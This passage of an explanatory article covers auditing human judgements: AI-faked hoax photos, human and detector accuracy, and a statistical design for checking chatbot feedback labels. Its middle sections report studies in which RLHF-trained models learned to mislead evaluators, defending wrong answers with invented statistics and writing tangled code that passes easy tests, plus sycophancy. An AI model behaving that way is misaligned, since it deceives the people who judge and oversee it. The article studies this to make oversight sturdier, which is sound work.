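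Paid participants don't necessarily cheat whenever they can. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, without enforcing the request, and found no sign that any of them had. On MTurk they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers got worse. Measuring how much money itself matters requires an experiment that varies the incentives. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered a trial with about 3,000 Prolific participants that is due to finish on 31 December 2026.

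## Photographs and answers made by a model

Two people can make the same mistake, even if neither has an incentive to, when what they are judging misleads them both. AI models make it easier to mislead both. A volunteer can now submit a convincing picture of something that never happened, and chatbot developers train their models to produce answers that people similar to earlier raters would approve of.

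### The bridge in Lancaster

After a minor earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England, on the night of 3 December 2025, a picture on social media seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, which carries the West Coast Main Line. *Trains cancelled over fake bridge collapse image*, by Toase and O'Neill for the BBC, reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped trains over the bridge until staff had inspected it. The bridge was undamaged, and the line fully reopened at about 02:00. The hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, some as far away as Scotland. Many of them were held up behind earlier trains.

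An AI tool probably made the picture. A BBC journalist gave it to a chatbot, which pointed out places that somebody might have altered. Abo Marq (2025), in *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*, reports further clues from Naomi Owusu, who runs a publishing platform. The light looked too intense, the fallen stones looked oddly fresh, and a metal fence that normally stands there was missing. Owusu said none of these details was proof by itself.

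Suppose Network Rail had shown the picture to fifty people instead of sending engineers. Even if all fifty had called it a fake, the bridge might still have been unsafe, because there had just been an earthquake. If they had called it genuine, it could still have shown a different bridge or old damage. The engineers' inspection established whether trains could cross, regardless of whether the picture was real.

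### The crocodile in Singapore

A site visit does not always settle the matter in 90 minutes. On 20 August 2026, a landscaper named Ye Lin photographed Pandan Reservoir in Singapore and used an AI tool to add a crocodile. Chua (2026), in *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image*, reports that he did it for his own amusement and told a colleague he had seen the animal. He worked for a contractor of PUB, the national water agency. The report reached PUB at about 3 pm, according to Singh (2026) in *Fake crocodile sighting at Pandan Reservoir investigated by police*. PUB had all rowing and canoeing suspended and began a search with the National Parks Board. PUB said, based on the photo, that the animal was probably an estuarine crocodile.

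That may well have been a correct identification of the animal in the picture. iNaturalist users could have agreed on the species and still known nothing about the reservoir. Local knowledge would not have exposed the claim either, because estuarine crocodiles live in the straits on both sides of Singapore, and people had seen crocodiles elsewhere along the coast in April and May. Someone who knew the Lancaster bridge could have noticed the missing fence, but the background at Pandan was a real photograph of the right place, so it would have matched any earlier picture.

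The searchers could not easily disprove the report, because a crocodile that nobody can find may be under water. Ye Lin used the AI tool again to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. He was caught only when a PUB employee found screenshots of the AI chat on his phone. On 3 December 2026 a court sentenced Ye Lin to five weeks in jail.

Two similar cases involved fake crocodiles. OECD's *AI-Generated Crocodile Image Causes Public Disruption and Fine in An Giang* (2026) describes a woman in Vietnam who reported a fake crocodile in a canal to the authorities. According to Khaosod English's *Student admits creating AI crocodile photo that sparked school panic* (2026), a student in Thailand used AI to make a picture of a crocodile inside a flooded school, and a local foundation shared it after a member of the public sent it in for verification.

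These cases suggest that a project should look for evidence from a different source, such as a photograph by someone else at the same place or a reading from a nearby instrument. More material from the original reporter is much less useful, as PUB's contractor found.

### How well people recognise AI images

Viewers could still help by weeding out fakes, if they could recognise them. Their accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analyses Microsoft's online quiz, in which more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images and were right 62% of the time. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) puts their accuracy at 65% for faces and 59% for landscapes. Photo reports of floods, rivers and bridges are more like landscapes than faces.

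Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. The 165 participants were right 54% of the time, and repeated attempts helped little. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 people saw only portraits and were right about 85% of the time. They were right on 80% of images from ChatGPT and 89% of those from Google's Imagen 3.

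Images from newer generators are harder to recognise as AI-made. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. These percentages cover only AI images, so someone who called every picture fake would score 100%. Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested 104 people on landscapes, buildings and interiors and also found lower detection rates for more advanced models, according to the summary in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026).

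Most of these tests probably overstate how well people would spot hoaxes. Hullman and Groh (2025) collected nearly 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people and found that accuracy depended partly on whether a person had hand-picked the AI images. A hoaxer can make twenty versions and send the best one. The viewers also knew that some of the pictures were fake, which a volunteer reading a water level would have no particular reason to suspect.

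Even 85% accuracy would not be enough to screen reports if fakes are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 reports are fake, and viewers do as well as those 1,667 people did on portraits. They would flag eight or nine of the fakes, along with about 142 genuine photographs. A project could not reject every report they flagged, but it could ask for more evidence.

Asking viewers how sure they are would help only a little. Among the same 1,667 people, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.38. Researchers in Australia tested 125 people, 36 of them with exceptional face-recognition ability, and found that people are overconfident about spotting AI-generated faces (ANU, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026).

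Training helps more. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report that a 30-minute course raised 32 intelligence analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 points on real images. If half the images were real, accuracy on fakes rose by only about 4 points, so the course mostly taught analysts to stop suspecting genuine photographs.

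### What a larger crowd adds

If each viewer is right 54% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 viewers will be right about 79% of the time, and it takes about 420 viewers to reach 95%. But Pavão found that some images were consistently more deceptive than others, so viewers tend to make the same errors. If the errors of any two viewers have a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent viewers, whose majority is right only about 60% of the time.

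When most people would take a fake picture for real, adding votes makes it less likely to be caught. If 70% of people would be fooled, one viewer has a 30% chance of catching the fake, while a majority vote of 15 viewers, the number CrowdWater requires, has a 5% chance.

People spot generated pictures better when they can use information from outside the picture. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users examine images together, and argues that such groups may for now succeed where individuals fail. That seems plausible, because one person who finds the original photograph, or who knows that a fence should be there, can correct everybody else. If people vote without conferring, that person has only one vote among many. However, people who have discussed a picture no longer give independent judgements, which is a drawback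 for an auditor.

### Watermarks and detectors

Some AI companies mark the images their models produce. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible pattern that Google's image models add to a picture's pixels, and Google's software can check for it later. If the software finds the pattern, a Google model almost certainly made or edited the picture. If it finds nothing, the picture may be genuine, another company's model may have made it, or heavy editing may have destroyed the pattern.

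A positive result also doesn't show what the model changed. A volunteer who uses an AI tool to brighten a photograph of a real flood could end up with the same watermark as someone who invents a flood. A genuine photograph doesn't guarantee a true report either, since people can attach it to the wrong place or date. A watermark is useful evidence of how a picture was made, which finally settled the crocodile case, but it can't show whether a report is true.

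According to TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison for a fake crocodile* (2026), Ye Lin used Google's Gemini, so the picture should have carried Google's SynthID watermark, at least at first. But CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results* (2026) reports that PUB learned little from the tools it tried. A general detector estimates from the pixels whether a model produced them, and may not be able to read a particular company's watermark. Pictures like this one are also unusually hard for detectors because most of the image is a real photograph. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* cites New York Times tests in which detectors did badly on such mixtures and were better at confirming real images than at catching fakes.

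Police have more options. *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, mentions forensic examination in cases where people submit edited photos to mislead the authorities. A volunteer project could do that for a handful of reports at most.

### Answers selected for approval

Raters who compare chatbot answers do not face this problem, because they already know that a model wrote both. The answers can still mislead them, because training favours whatever raters approve of.

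Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Ten of the wrong ones are persuasive, and a rater approves each of them with 80% probability. The other 30 are visibly wrong, and the rater approves each with 10% probability. Right answers win approval 90% of the time. If the developer keeps only the approved answers, these remain on average:

| | Before selection | After selection |
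|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 10 | 8 |
| Visibly wrong | 30 | 3 |
| Share of answers that are right | 60% | 83% |
| Share of wrong answers that a second rater would approve | 27.5% | 61% |

Selection has made the answers much better, but it has also made the second rater a much worse check on them, because the errors left are mostly ones that fool people. Both raters have the same habits, and neither has become careless. Real training shifts the model towards the sort of answer that won approval, rather than keeping or discarding finished answers, but the effect on the remaining errors should be similar.

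An auditor can easily miss the change. If the known-answer items come from before selection, re-judges will catch 72.5% of the wrong answers among them, but 39% of the wrong answers among the current ones. Known-answer items therefore need to come from the model whose answers the raters are now judging.

### Testing people before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with human-style feedback and measured how well people could judge the models' answers before and after the training.

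In the reading task, each question had two possible answers and came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The model chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models, one trained on public votes from a chatbot comparison site and one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.

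In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. There was no large set of human judgements to learn from, so the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. These tests stood in for human judgements because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

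Each task used 250 questions with known answers. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had no reason to approve an answer they doubted. Approval rose in all three versions, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| | Reading, reward from public votes | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
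| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If a re-judge is right less than half the time, higher agreement means that more of the labels are wrong, according to the formula that converts agreement into accuracy.

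Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more errors after the model was trained, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. An auditor who replaced one of these evaluators with another would usually have found the same weakness.

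Wen and colleagues also report correlations for the programming task, which they used to justify the stand-in reward but which are relevant to second judgements too. Different evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the full set of tests (0.49). If evaluators had agreed only because they could each tell good programs from bad ones, the correlation between them would have been about $0.49 \times 0.49$, or 0.24. Something else must have produced the rest, most likely the simple tests that they all tended to write.

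In the reading task, a trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed it was correct. Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, it might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which revealed the error. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

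These models are far behind those of late 2026, which make fewer errors on such tasks, so the percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. Reading the passage at an ordinary speed would also take about a quarter of an hour, so the three-minute limit only allowed people to search for relevant parts. The stand-in reward also came close to training the programming model to pass easy tests. But when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, the answers improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. A reward model trained on hurried judgements will usually have similar flaws.

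Later work has explained parts of the general mechanism. Shapira and colleagues' proof about sycophancy covers one case, in which a chatbot learns to agree with people because raters prefer agreement. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that if a model's better answers also tend to carry an unwanted bias, training can strengthen that bias even when raters choose on quality alone.

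Re-judging would not reveal this bias, because every label can be correct. The chosen answer is the better one, so a second rater picks it too. Somebody has to look at the chosen answers as a group to see what they have in common besides being better.

### Can a model be the second judge?

If people share each other's weaknesses, an auditor might prefer to use a model, which costs very little, doesn't get tired, and is more accurate on some tasks. The leading models now beat young adults at recognising AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, but their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. An auditor who accepts the answers a model gives with high confidence, and sends only the rest to people, would miss some of the model's mistakes.

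Different models also make the same mistakes. The clearest measurement comes from Kohli's panel of nine models, whose votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) describes an everyday example. After an attack on a British train, the chatbot Grok told users that an AI-generated picture of an injured man appeared to be genuine. An AI summary from Google's image search described the same picture as a still from a BBC report. Anyone who consulted both would have received wrong answers from two companies' tools.

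Hahm and colleagues compared preference labels from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On pairs of answers, the models' kappa was 0.77, which means about 88% agreement if both options are equally common. When the models ranked several answers, their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, which means they put two answers in the same order about 74% of the time, ignoring ties. Agreement between models evidently depends on how fine a distinction they have to make. These figures don't measure how often both models were wrong.

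Hahm and colleagues also had people label the data in the same way as GPT-4.1. The model preferred an answer with the unwanted bias over one without it in 41% of pairs, and made the opposite choice in 0.1%. The corresponding figures for people were 36% and 1.3%. In the remaining pairs, the bias was present in both answers or in neither. The close match helps a developer who wants a cheap substitute for human raters, but it makes the model less useful to an auditor, because a judge that shares people's bias will confirm their choices. The totals don't show how often the model and a person agreed on a given pair.

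An auditor needs a judge whose mistakes fall on different items from the raters' mistakes, even if it makes more of them. In the earlier example, re-judges who were 85% accurate and had a shared error of 0.05 with the raters made the audit overestimate label accuracy by 14 points. Replacing them with a model that is only 80% accurate but has a shared error of 0.01 reduces the overestimate to about 3 points. Earlier research on faked videos gives some reason to hope that people and models make different mistakes. According to the review in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, a 2022 study by Groh and colleagues found that people and machine detectors made different errors, and that crowds could do better with a machine's help.

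Whether the same is true of feedback labels depends on the task and the model. A friendly tone may not affect a model's judgments, but the model may still accept the same invented statistic as a person. A model that supplied the reward would be a bad checker, because training has already selected answers that it scores highly, and it will approve the errors that remain. The model that wrote the answers is a doubtful checker too, because it may judge them using the same false information that caused the error. If some raters copied their choices from a chatbot, a related chatbot would also be a bad checker, because it will agree with those choices.

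An auditor can find out whether a human re-judge or the model shares fewer mistakes with the rater by having specialists check a random sample of pairs that all three have judged. Training keeps changing the answers, so a comparison made on last year's model may no longer hold.

### Giving the second judge better evidence

A model can also help a person re-judge an answer by looking for sources, writing tests or criticising the answer, while leaving the decision to the person. The best evidence that such help matters for preference labels is the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, but it tested search engines, code execution and AI assistants together, so it can't show which helped most.

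The programming task in Wen and colleagues' study shows why giving evaluators a tool isn't enough. The evaluators could run any test they liked, but they still accepted wrong programs because the tests they thought of were easy. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. The program would have had about a 0.5% chance ($0.268^4$) of passing four tests drawn at random from that set. So an auditor should supply difficult tests from another source instead of asking the re-judge to invent some in ten minutes.

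A simpler aid for the reading task is a text search, which can show within seconds whether a quotation the model uses to support its answer appears in the passage. The search would catch every invented quotation. It would miss real quotations taken out of context, which also appeared in the study, so someone still has to read the surrounding paragraph, but that takes far less time than reading the whole passage.

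Critiques need more care because a re-judge may believe a model's claim that an answer contains a false date without checking it, and several re-judges who believe the same mistaken critique will all make the same error. Wen and colleagues list ways of using models to assist evaluators, such as splitting up tasks, generating test cases, writing critiques and staging debates. They note that most of this research had not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here.

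The risk is smaller if the critique has to include something the re-judge can check without trusting the model. Instead of only calling a program wrong, the critique could include the claim that it crashes on an empty list, which the re-judge can confirm with one run. For a disputed fact, the critique could include a link to a reliable page and the sentence that settles the point. Checking this evidence, like inspecting Carlisle Bridge, gives a result that does not depend on how convincing the answer looks. This does not help when nothing outside the two answers could settle the choice, as with tone.

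## A worked design for auditing feedback labels

A developer has bought 100,000 feedback labels and wants to know how many are wrong before training on them. All numbers and prices in this illustration are invented. The audit covers only labels with a correct answer, so the developer has already set aside the pairs that depend on taste.

The auditor samples 2,000 labels at random, in proportion to the size of each task type. If factual questions make up 40% of the batch, they supply 800 of the sampled labels, and if questions about drug interactions make up 2%, they supply 40. One new person then judges each pair, so the auditor doesn't need a rule for when to stop collecting votes, like the one Salk and colleagues devised for images.

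### Choosing the re-judges

The re-judges should come from a separate pool, ideally through a different vendor, because people who trained together may have learned the same misreading of the guidelines. The auditor pays them by the hour, with no bonus for agreeing with anyone else's choice. They see the prompt and both answers, in a new random order, but not the original labeler's choice. The software saves their first judgment before they can revise it.

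People in separate pools can still make the same mistakes, for instance by asking the same chatbot. A score that accounts for a chatbot's answers can expose some copying, but Zhang and colleagues expect that catching every kind of cheating may require many checks against correct answers. To see how much the separate pool helps, the auditor could also give some of the pairs to people from the original pool and compare how many wrong labels each group upholds.

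The auditor hires 20 re-judges and gives each of them 100 sampled pairs, with 25 known-answer items mixed in. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says such items need answers that are certain and the same format as the ordinary work. If careful people split evenly on a pair, the auditor can't infer anything about effort from a "wrong" answer. If an item looks like a test, people will concentrate on it and relax afterwards.

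They suggest letting a reward model pick the pairs it is surest about, then having experts remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the reward model's surest 10% of pairs matched the human choice more than 90% of the time. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, they compared these ordinary-looking pairs with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The ordinary-looking pairs were better at separating people who did accurate work on the other pairs from people who did not.

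With 25 items and a pass mark of 18, only about 2% of people who guess will pass, compared with 97% of people who are 85% accurate. About half of those who are 70% accurate will pass, so the test screens out most guessers but ranks people poorly. A longer test would measure accuracy better, but in the model that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, it also lets people who are paid for passing reduce their effort until their accuracy is just above the pass mark, because luck matters less.

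These items are easier than the rest of the batch, so they can catch inattention but would overstate the re-judges' accuracy. The second stage gives a better estimate.

### Checking the disputed labels and some of the others

The re-judges dispute 500 labels and uphold 1,500. Specialists then check all 500 disputed labels and a random 300 of the upheld ones, using reference answers. They run the code, look up the dose or read the rule. The auditor shuffles the 800 pairs and hides both earlier choices, so the specialists don't know which labels the re-judges disputed.

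| | Disputed | Upheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the sample | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Labels the specialists check | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Labels they find wrong | 300 (60%) | 24 (8%) | 324 |
| Estimated wrong labels in the sample | 300 | 120 | 420 |

Each upheld label that the specialists check represents five, so the 24 wrong ones become 120. The estimated error rate is

$$\frac{300 + 120}{2000} = 21\%.$$

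Its variance has two parts, one from sampling only 2,000 labels and the other from checking only 300 of the 1,500 upheld ones:

$$\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{2000} + 0.75^2 \times \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{300} \times \left(1 - \frac{300}{1500}\right) \approx 0.00019.$$

The square root is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points at 95% confidence.

If the specialists had checked only the disputed labels, the auditor would have underestimated the error rate at 15%, or 300 wrong labels in 2,000. Dividing the 324 wrong labels by the 800 checked would overestimate it at 40.5%, because disputed labels make up most of the 800 but only a quarter of the sample.

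Medical researchers have known about both mistakes for years. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes the same two-stage design for medical tests and warns that the simple formulas give biased results with it. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference. They report that retesting only the disagreements is generally not recommended because it biases the estimates. They think versions that also retest some agreements need more research.

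Some laboratories still retest only the disagreements. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with another test on 86 results, and a third test matched the new one in 64% of them. The researchers acknowledge that this retesting can't establish which results were correct.

The second stage also measures the error that raters and re-judges share. The re-judges upheld 120 wrong labels and disputed 200 correct ones, so they were wrong on 320 of the 2,000 pairs, or 16%. If their errors had been independent of the raters', they would have upheld 16% of the 420 wrong labels, or about 67. The other 53 are the shared error, which makes $k$ about 0.026. An auditor who knew only that the re-judges were 84% accurate and agreed with 75% of the labels would have estimated an error rate of 13% with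 the agreement formula, instead of 21%.

The estimate still depends on the specialists' accuracy. If they make random mistakes on 5% of their checks, the true error rate is about 18%. Nearly all of the difference from the estimate comes from the upheld labels, where false alarms would account for more than half of the 24 errors. A second specialist should therefore recheck those 24 labels, along with a random selection of the others.

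### Small task types and individual raters

The 40 labels on drug interactions are too few for a useful estimate. Suppose the re-judges dispute 10 of them and uphold 30. The specialists check all 10 disputed labels and find six wrong. They check the upheld labels at the same rate of one in five, which is only six labels. If those six are all correct, the estimated error rate is 6/40, or 15%. If one is wrong, it represents five labels, and the estimate rises to 11/40, or 27.5%.

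Checking all 40 would help, but not enough. If eight of them were wrong, the error rate for the task type could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. The auditor has to sample this type separately, as with iNaturalist's rare species. Checking about 250 of the batch's 2,000 drug-interaction labels would give a margin of error of 5 points.

The sample is also too small to assess individual raters. If 200 people produced the batch, the sample contains about ten labels from each. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many labels an expert would have to inspect to distinguish a rater who considers every pair from one who guesses on a tenth or a fifth of them. The number is between 100 and 500 on three public datasets with many close pairs, and much smaller on a fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert could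 have to inspect a few hundred of them every week. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, and would then need someone to check the experts.

### What to store with each label

CrowdWater players can check a report because the volunteer's photograph is stored with it. The equivalent for a feedback label is the whole conversation and both answers exactly as the rater saw them, including their order. The developer should also keep the date, the versions of the model and the guidelines, and the rater's first choice.

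For some tasks, the rater can also take a few seconds to add evidence, such as a source, a failed test or the words in an answer that break a written rule. Re-judges should see this evidence only after they have chosen an answer, because it usually reveals the original choice.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) store the reasons for a label in a form that a computer can check. A language model answers fixed questions about a prompt, such as what its topic is, whether it has a historical setting and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions. The model also records whether each response to the prompt is a refusal and whether it gives useful information. Eight written rules turn these records into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is preferred.

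For example, the question "Why did Victorian poisoners favour arsenic?" might have one answer that explains and another that refuses. If the model records a sensitive topic, a historical setting and no request for a method, then under the rules the explanation counts as helpful and the refusal as unjustified, so the explanation wins. If the model wrongly records a request for step-by-step instructions, the explanation counts as harmful and the refusal as justified, so the refusal wins. Anyone can recompute either label from the record, but the second label is wrong because the record is wrong.

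Lyu and Rahmani measured separately whether their labels were reproducible and whether they were correct. They reproduced all 465 labels exactly from the stored records. They then compared the model's answers on 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. Among the prompts it managed to process, the model agreed with the majority on 100% about whether the setting was fictional, but on only 76% about whether the prompt contained a request for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 disagreements about instructions, the model labeled the prompt as a request and the majority did not, which is the mistake in the arsenic example.

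The records also showed a fault that would have been invisible in the finished labels. In an earlier version, the model read the prompt again with each answer, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently depending on the answer. Reading each prompt once and using that description for both answers reversed 65 of the 465 labels.

A human rater could answer the same kind of questions, and a re-judge who disagreed could point to the answer they disputed. This would take longer than a single click, and Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether the records help people find more errors. The method also works best for labels that follow from written rules, since few people could reduce their reasons for preferring one explanation of gravity over another to a list of yes-or-no answers.

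### Combining many cheap judgements with a few good ones

A model could judge all 100,000 labels for less than it costs to have people judge 2,000. Its errors would bias a simple count, but specialists can measure the bias on a random sample and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Say the model disputes 30% of the labels that specialists haven't checked. On a random sample, it disputes 31% and specialists find 22% wrong, so it overstates the error rate by 9 points. The corrected estimate is 30% minus 9 points, or 21%. In general,

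$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unchecked}} + \big(\bar z_{\text{checked}} - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{checked}}\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the share of labels the model disputes, $\bar z$ is the share the specialists find wrong, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets. The example uses $\lambda = 1$, while $\lambda = 0$ ignores the model. For any $\lambda$ chosen beforehand, the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is.

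The correction is essential. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared translation systems whose true differences in human scores were known. The 95% confidence intervals computed only from one language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Combining the model's scores with a few human ones raised the rate to nearly 95%, and the intervals were narrower than with those few human scores alone.

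The Rogan–Gladen method, an older correction, works like the agreement formula but uses separate rates for how often the judge disputes wrong labels and how often it disputes correct ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this method in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to the audit. It assumes that a model as accurate as the re-judges has judged the whole batch and that specialists have checked 500 randomly chosen labels.

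| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Specialists' checks alone | 3.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.4 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered, best $\lambda$ | 3.0 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the auditor would do better to ignore the model. Chen and colleagues show that, for labels that are either right or wrong, no method is more precise in large samples than the version with the best $\lambda$, unless it makes further assumptions. That version is equivalent to counting each disputed label as 0.6 of an error and each upheld label as 0.08 of an error, which is how the two-stage audit reaches 21%.

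A cheap judge saves more specialist work the more closely its judgements follow the specialists'. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the two sets of judgements, if the cheap ones far outnumber the specialists'. In the audit, the correlation between disputing a label and the label being wrong is 0.55, so the saving could reach about 31%.

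The number of human judgements a model can save varies in practice. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched human preferences 68% of the time. If people chose each option about equally often, that is a correlation of about 0.37, which would save only 13% of the human judgements needed to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a better result for ranking search results. Adding a model's judgements to 30 human annotations cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, which would have taken about 48 human annotations without the model.

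Keeping the model's probabilities as well as its final choices can also make the estimate more precise, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). An auditor with only a few dozen specialist checks should be cautious about the standard significance test, which Gao, Sicilia and Shi found can give too many false alarms in small samples. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume earlier results don't influence which items people judge next, so the auditor should also fix the sampling plan in advance.

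### What the audit costs and where it fails

The two-stage audit takes 3,300 judgements, with 2,000 on sampled pairs, 500 on known-answer items and 800 by specialists. If each specialist judgement costs $25 and each of the others costs $1, the total is $22,500, or 4.5% of a $500,000 labelling contract.

The crowd adds little to the precision of the estimate. Specialists working alone could reach the same margin of error with about 860 random checks, for $21,500, so a developer who wants only the error rate could skip the re-judges. In this design, the re-judges mainly help find mistakes. With their help, the specialists see 324 wrong labels instead of about 180 and can look for patterns in them.

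The crowd's judgements would be more useful if the specialists instead checked 300 disputed and 500 upheld labels. The margin of error would shrink from 2.7 points to 2.5, and specialists working alone would need about 1,050 checks to match that. The 2,500 crowd judgements would therefore save about 250 specialist checks, so they are worth buying if a specialist check costs more than ten times as much as a crowd judgement. However, the specialists would see only about 220 wrong labels.

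None of this works for labels that depend on taste, because the specialists have no reference answer. When no reference standard exists for a disease, the FDA tells companies to report how often two tests agree without calling it accuracy. For labels about tone, a developer can likewise report agreement rather than accuracy.

The design also fails when a correct answer exists but nobody can get it in time. For example, specialists can't look up whether a research idea will succeed. If specialists disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about mental health replies, the audit's result depends mostly on which specialist the developer hired. And if an answer is persuasive enough to mislead the specialists too, they will uphold the wrong label.

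The sample can miss rare errors. If somebody has planted 100 harmful labels in the batch, the sample of 2,000 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A developer who suspects sabotage should search the whole batch for suspicious labels instead.
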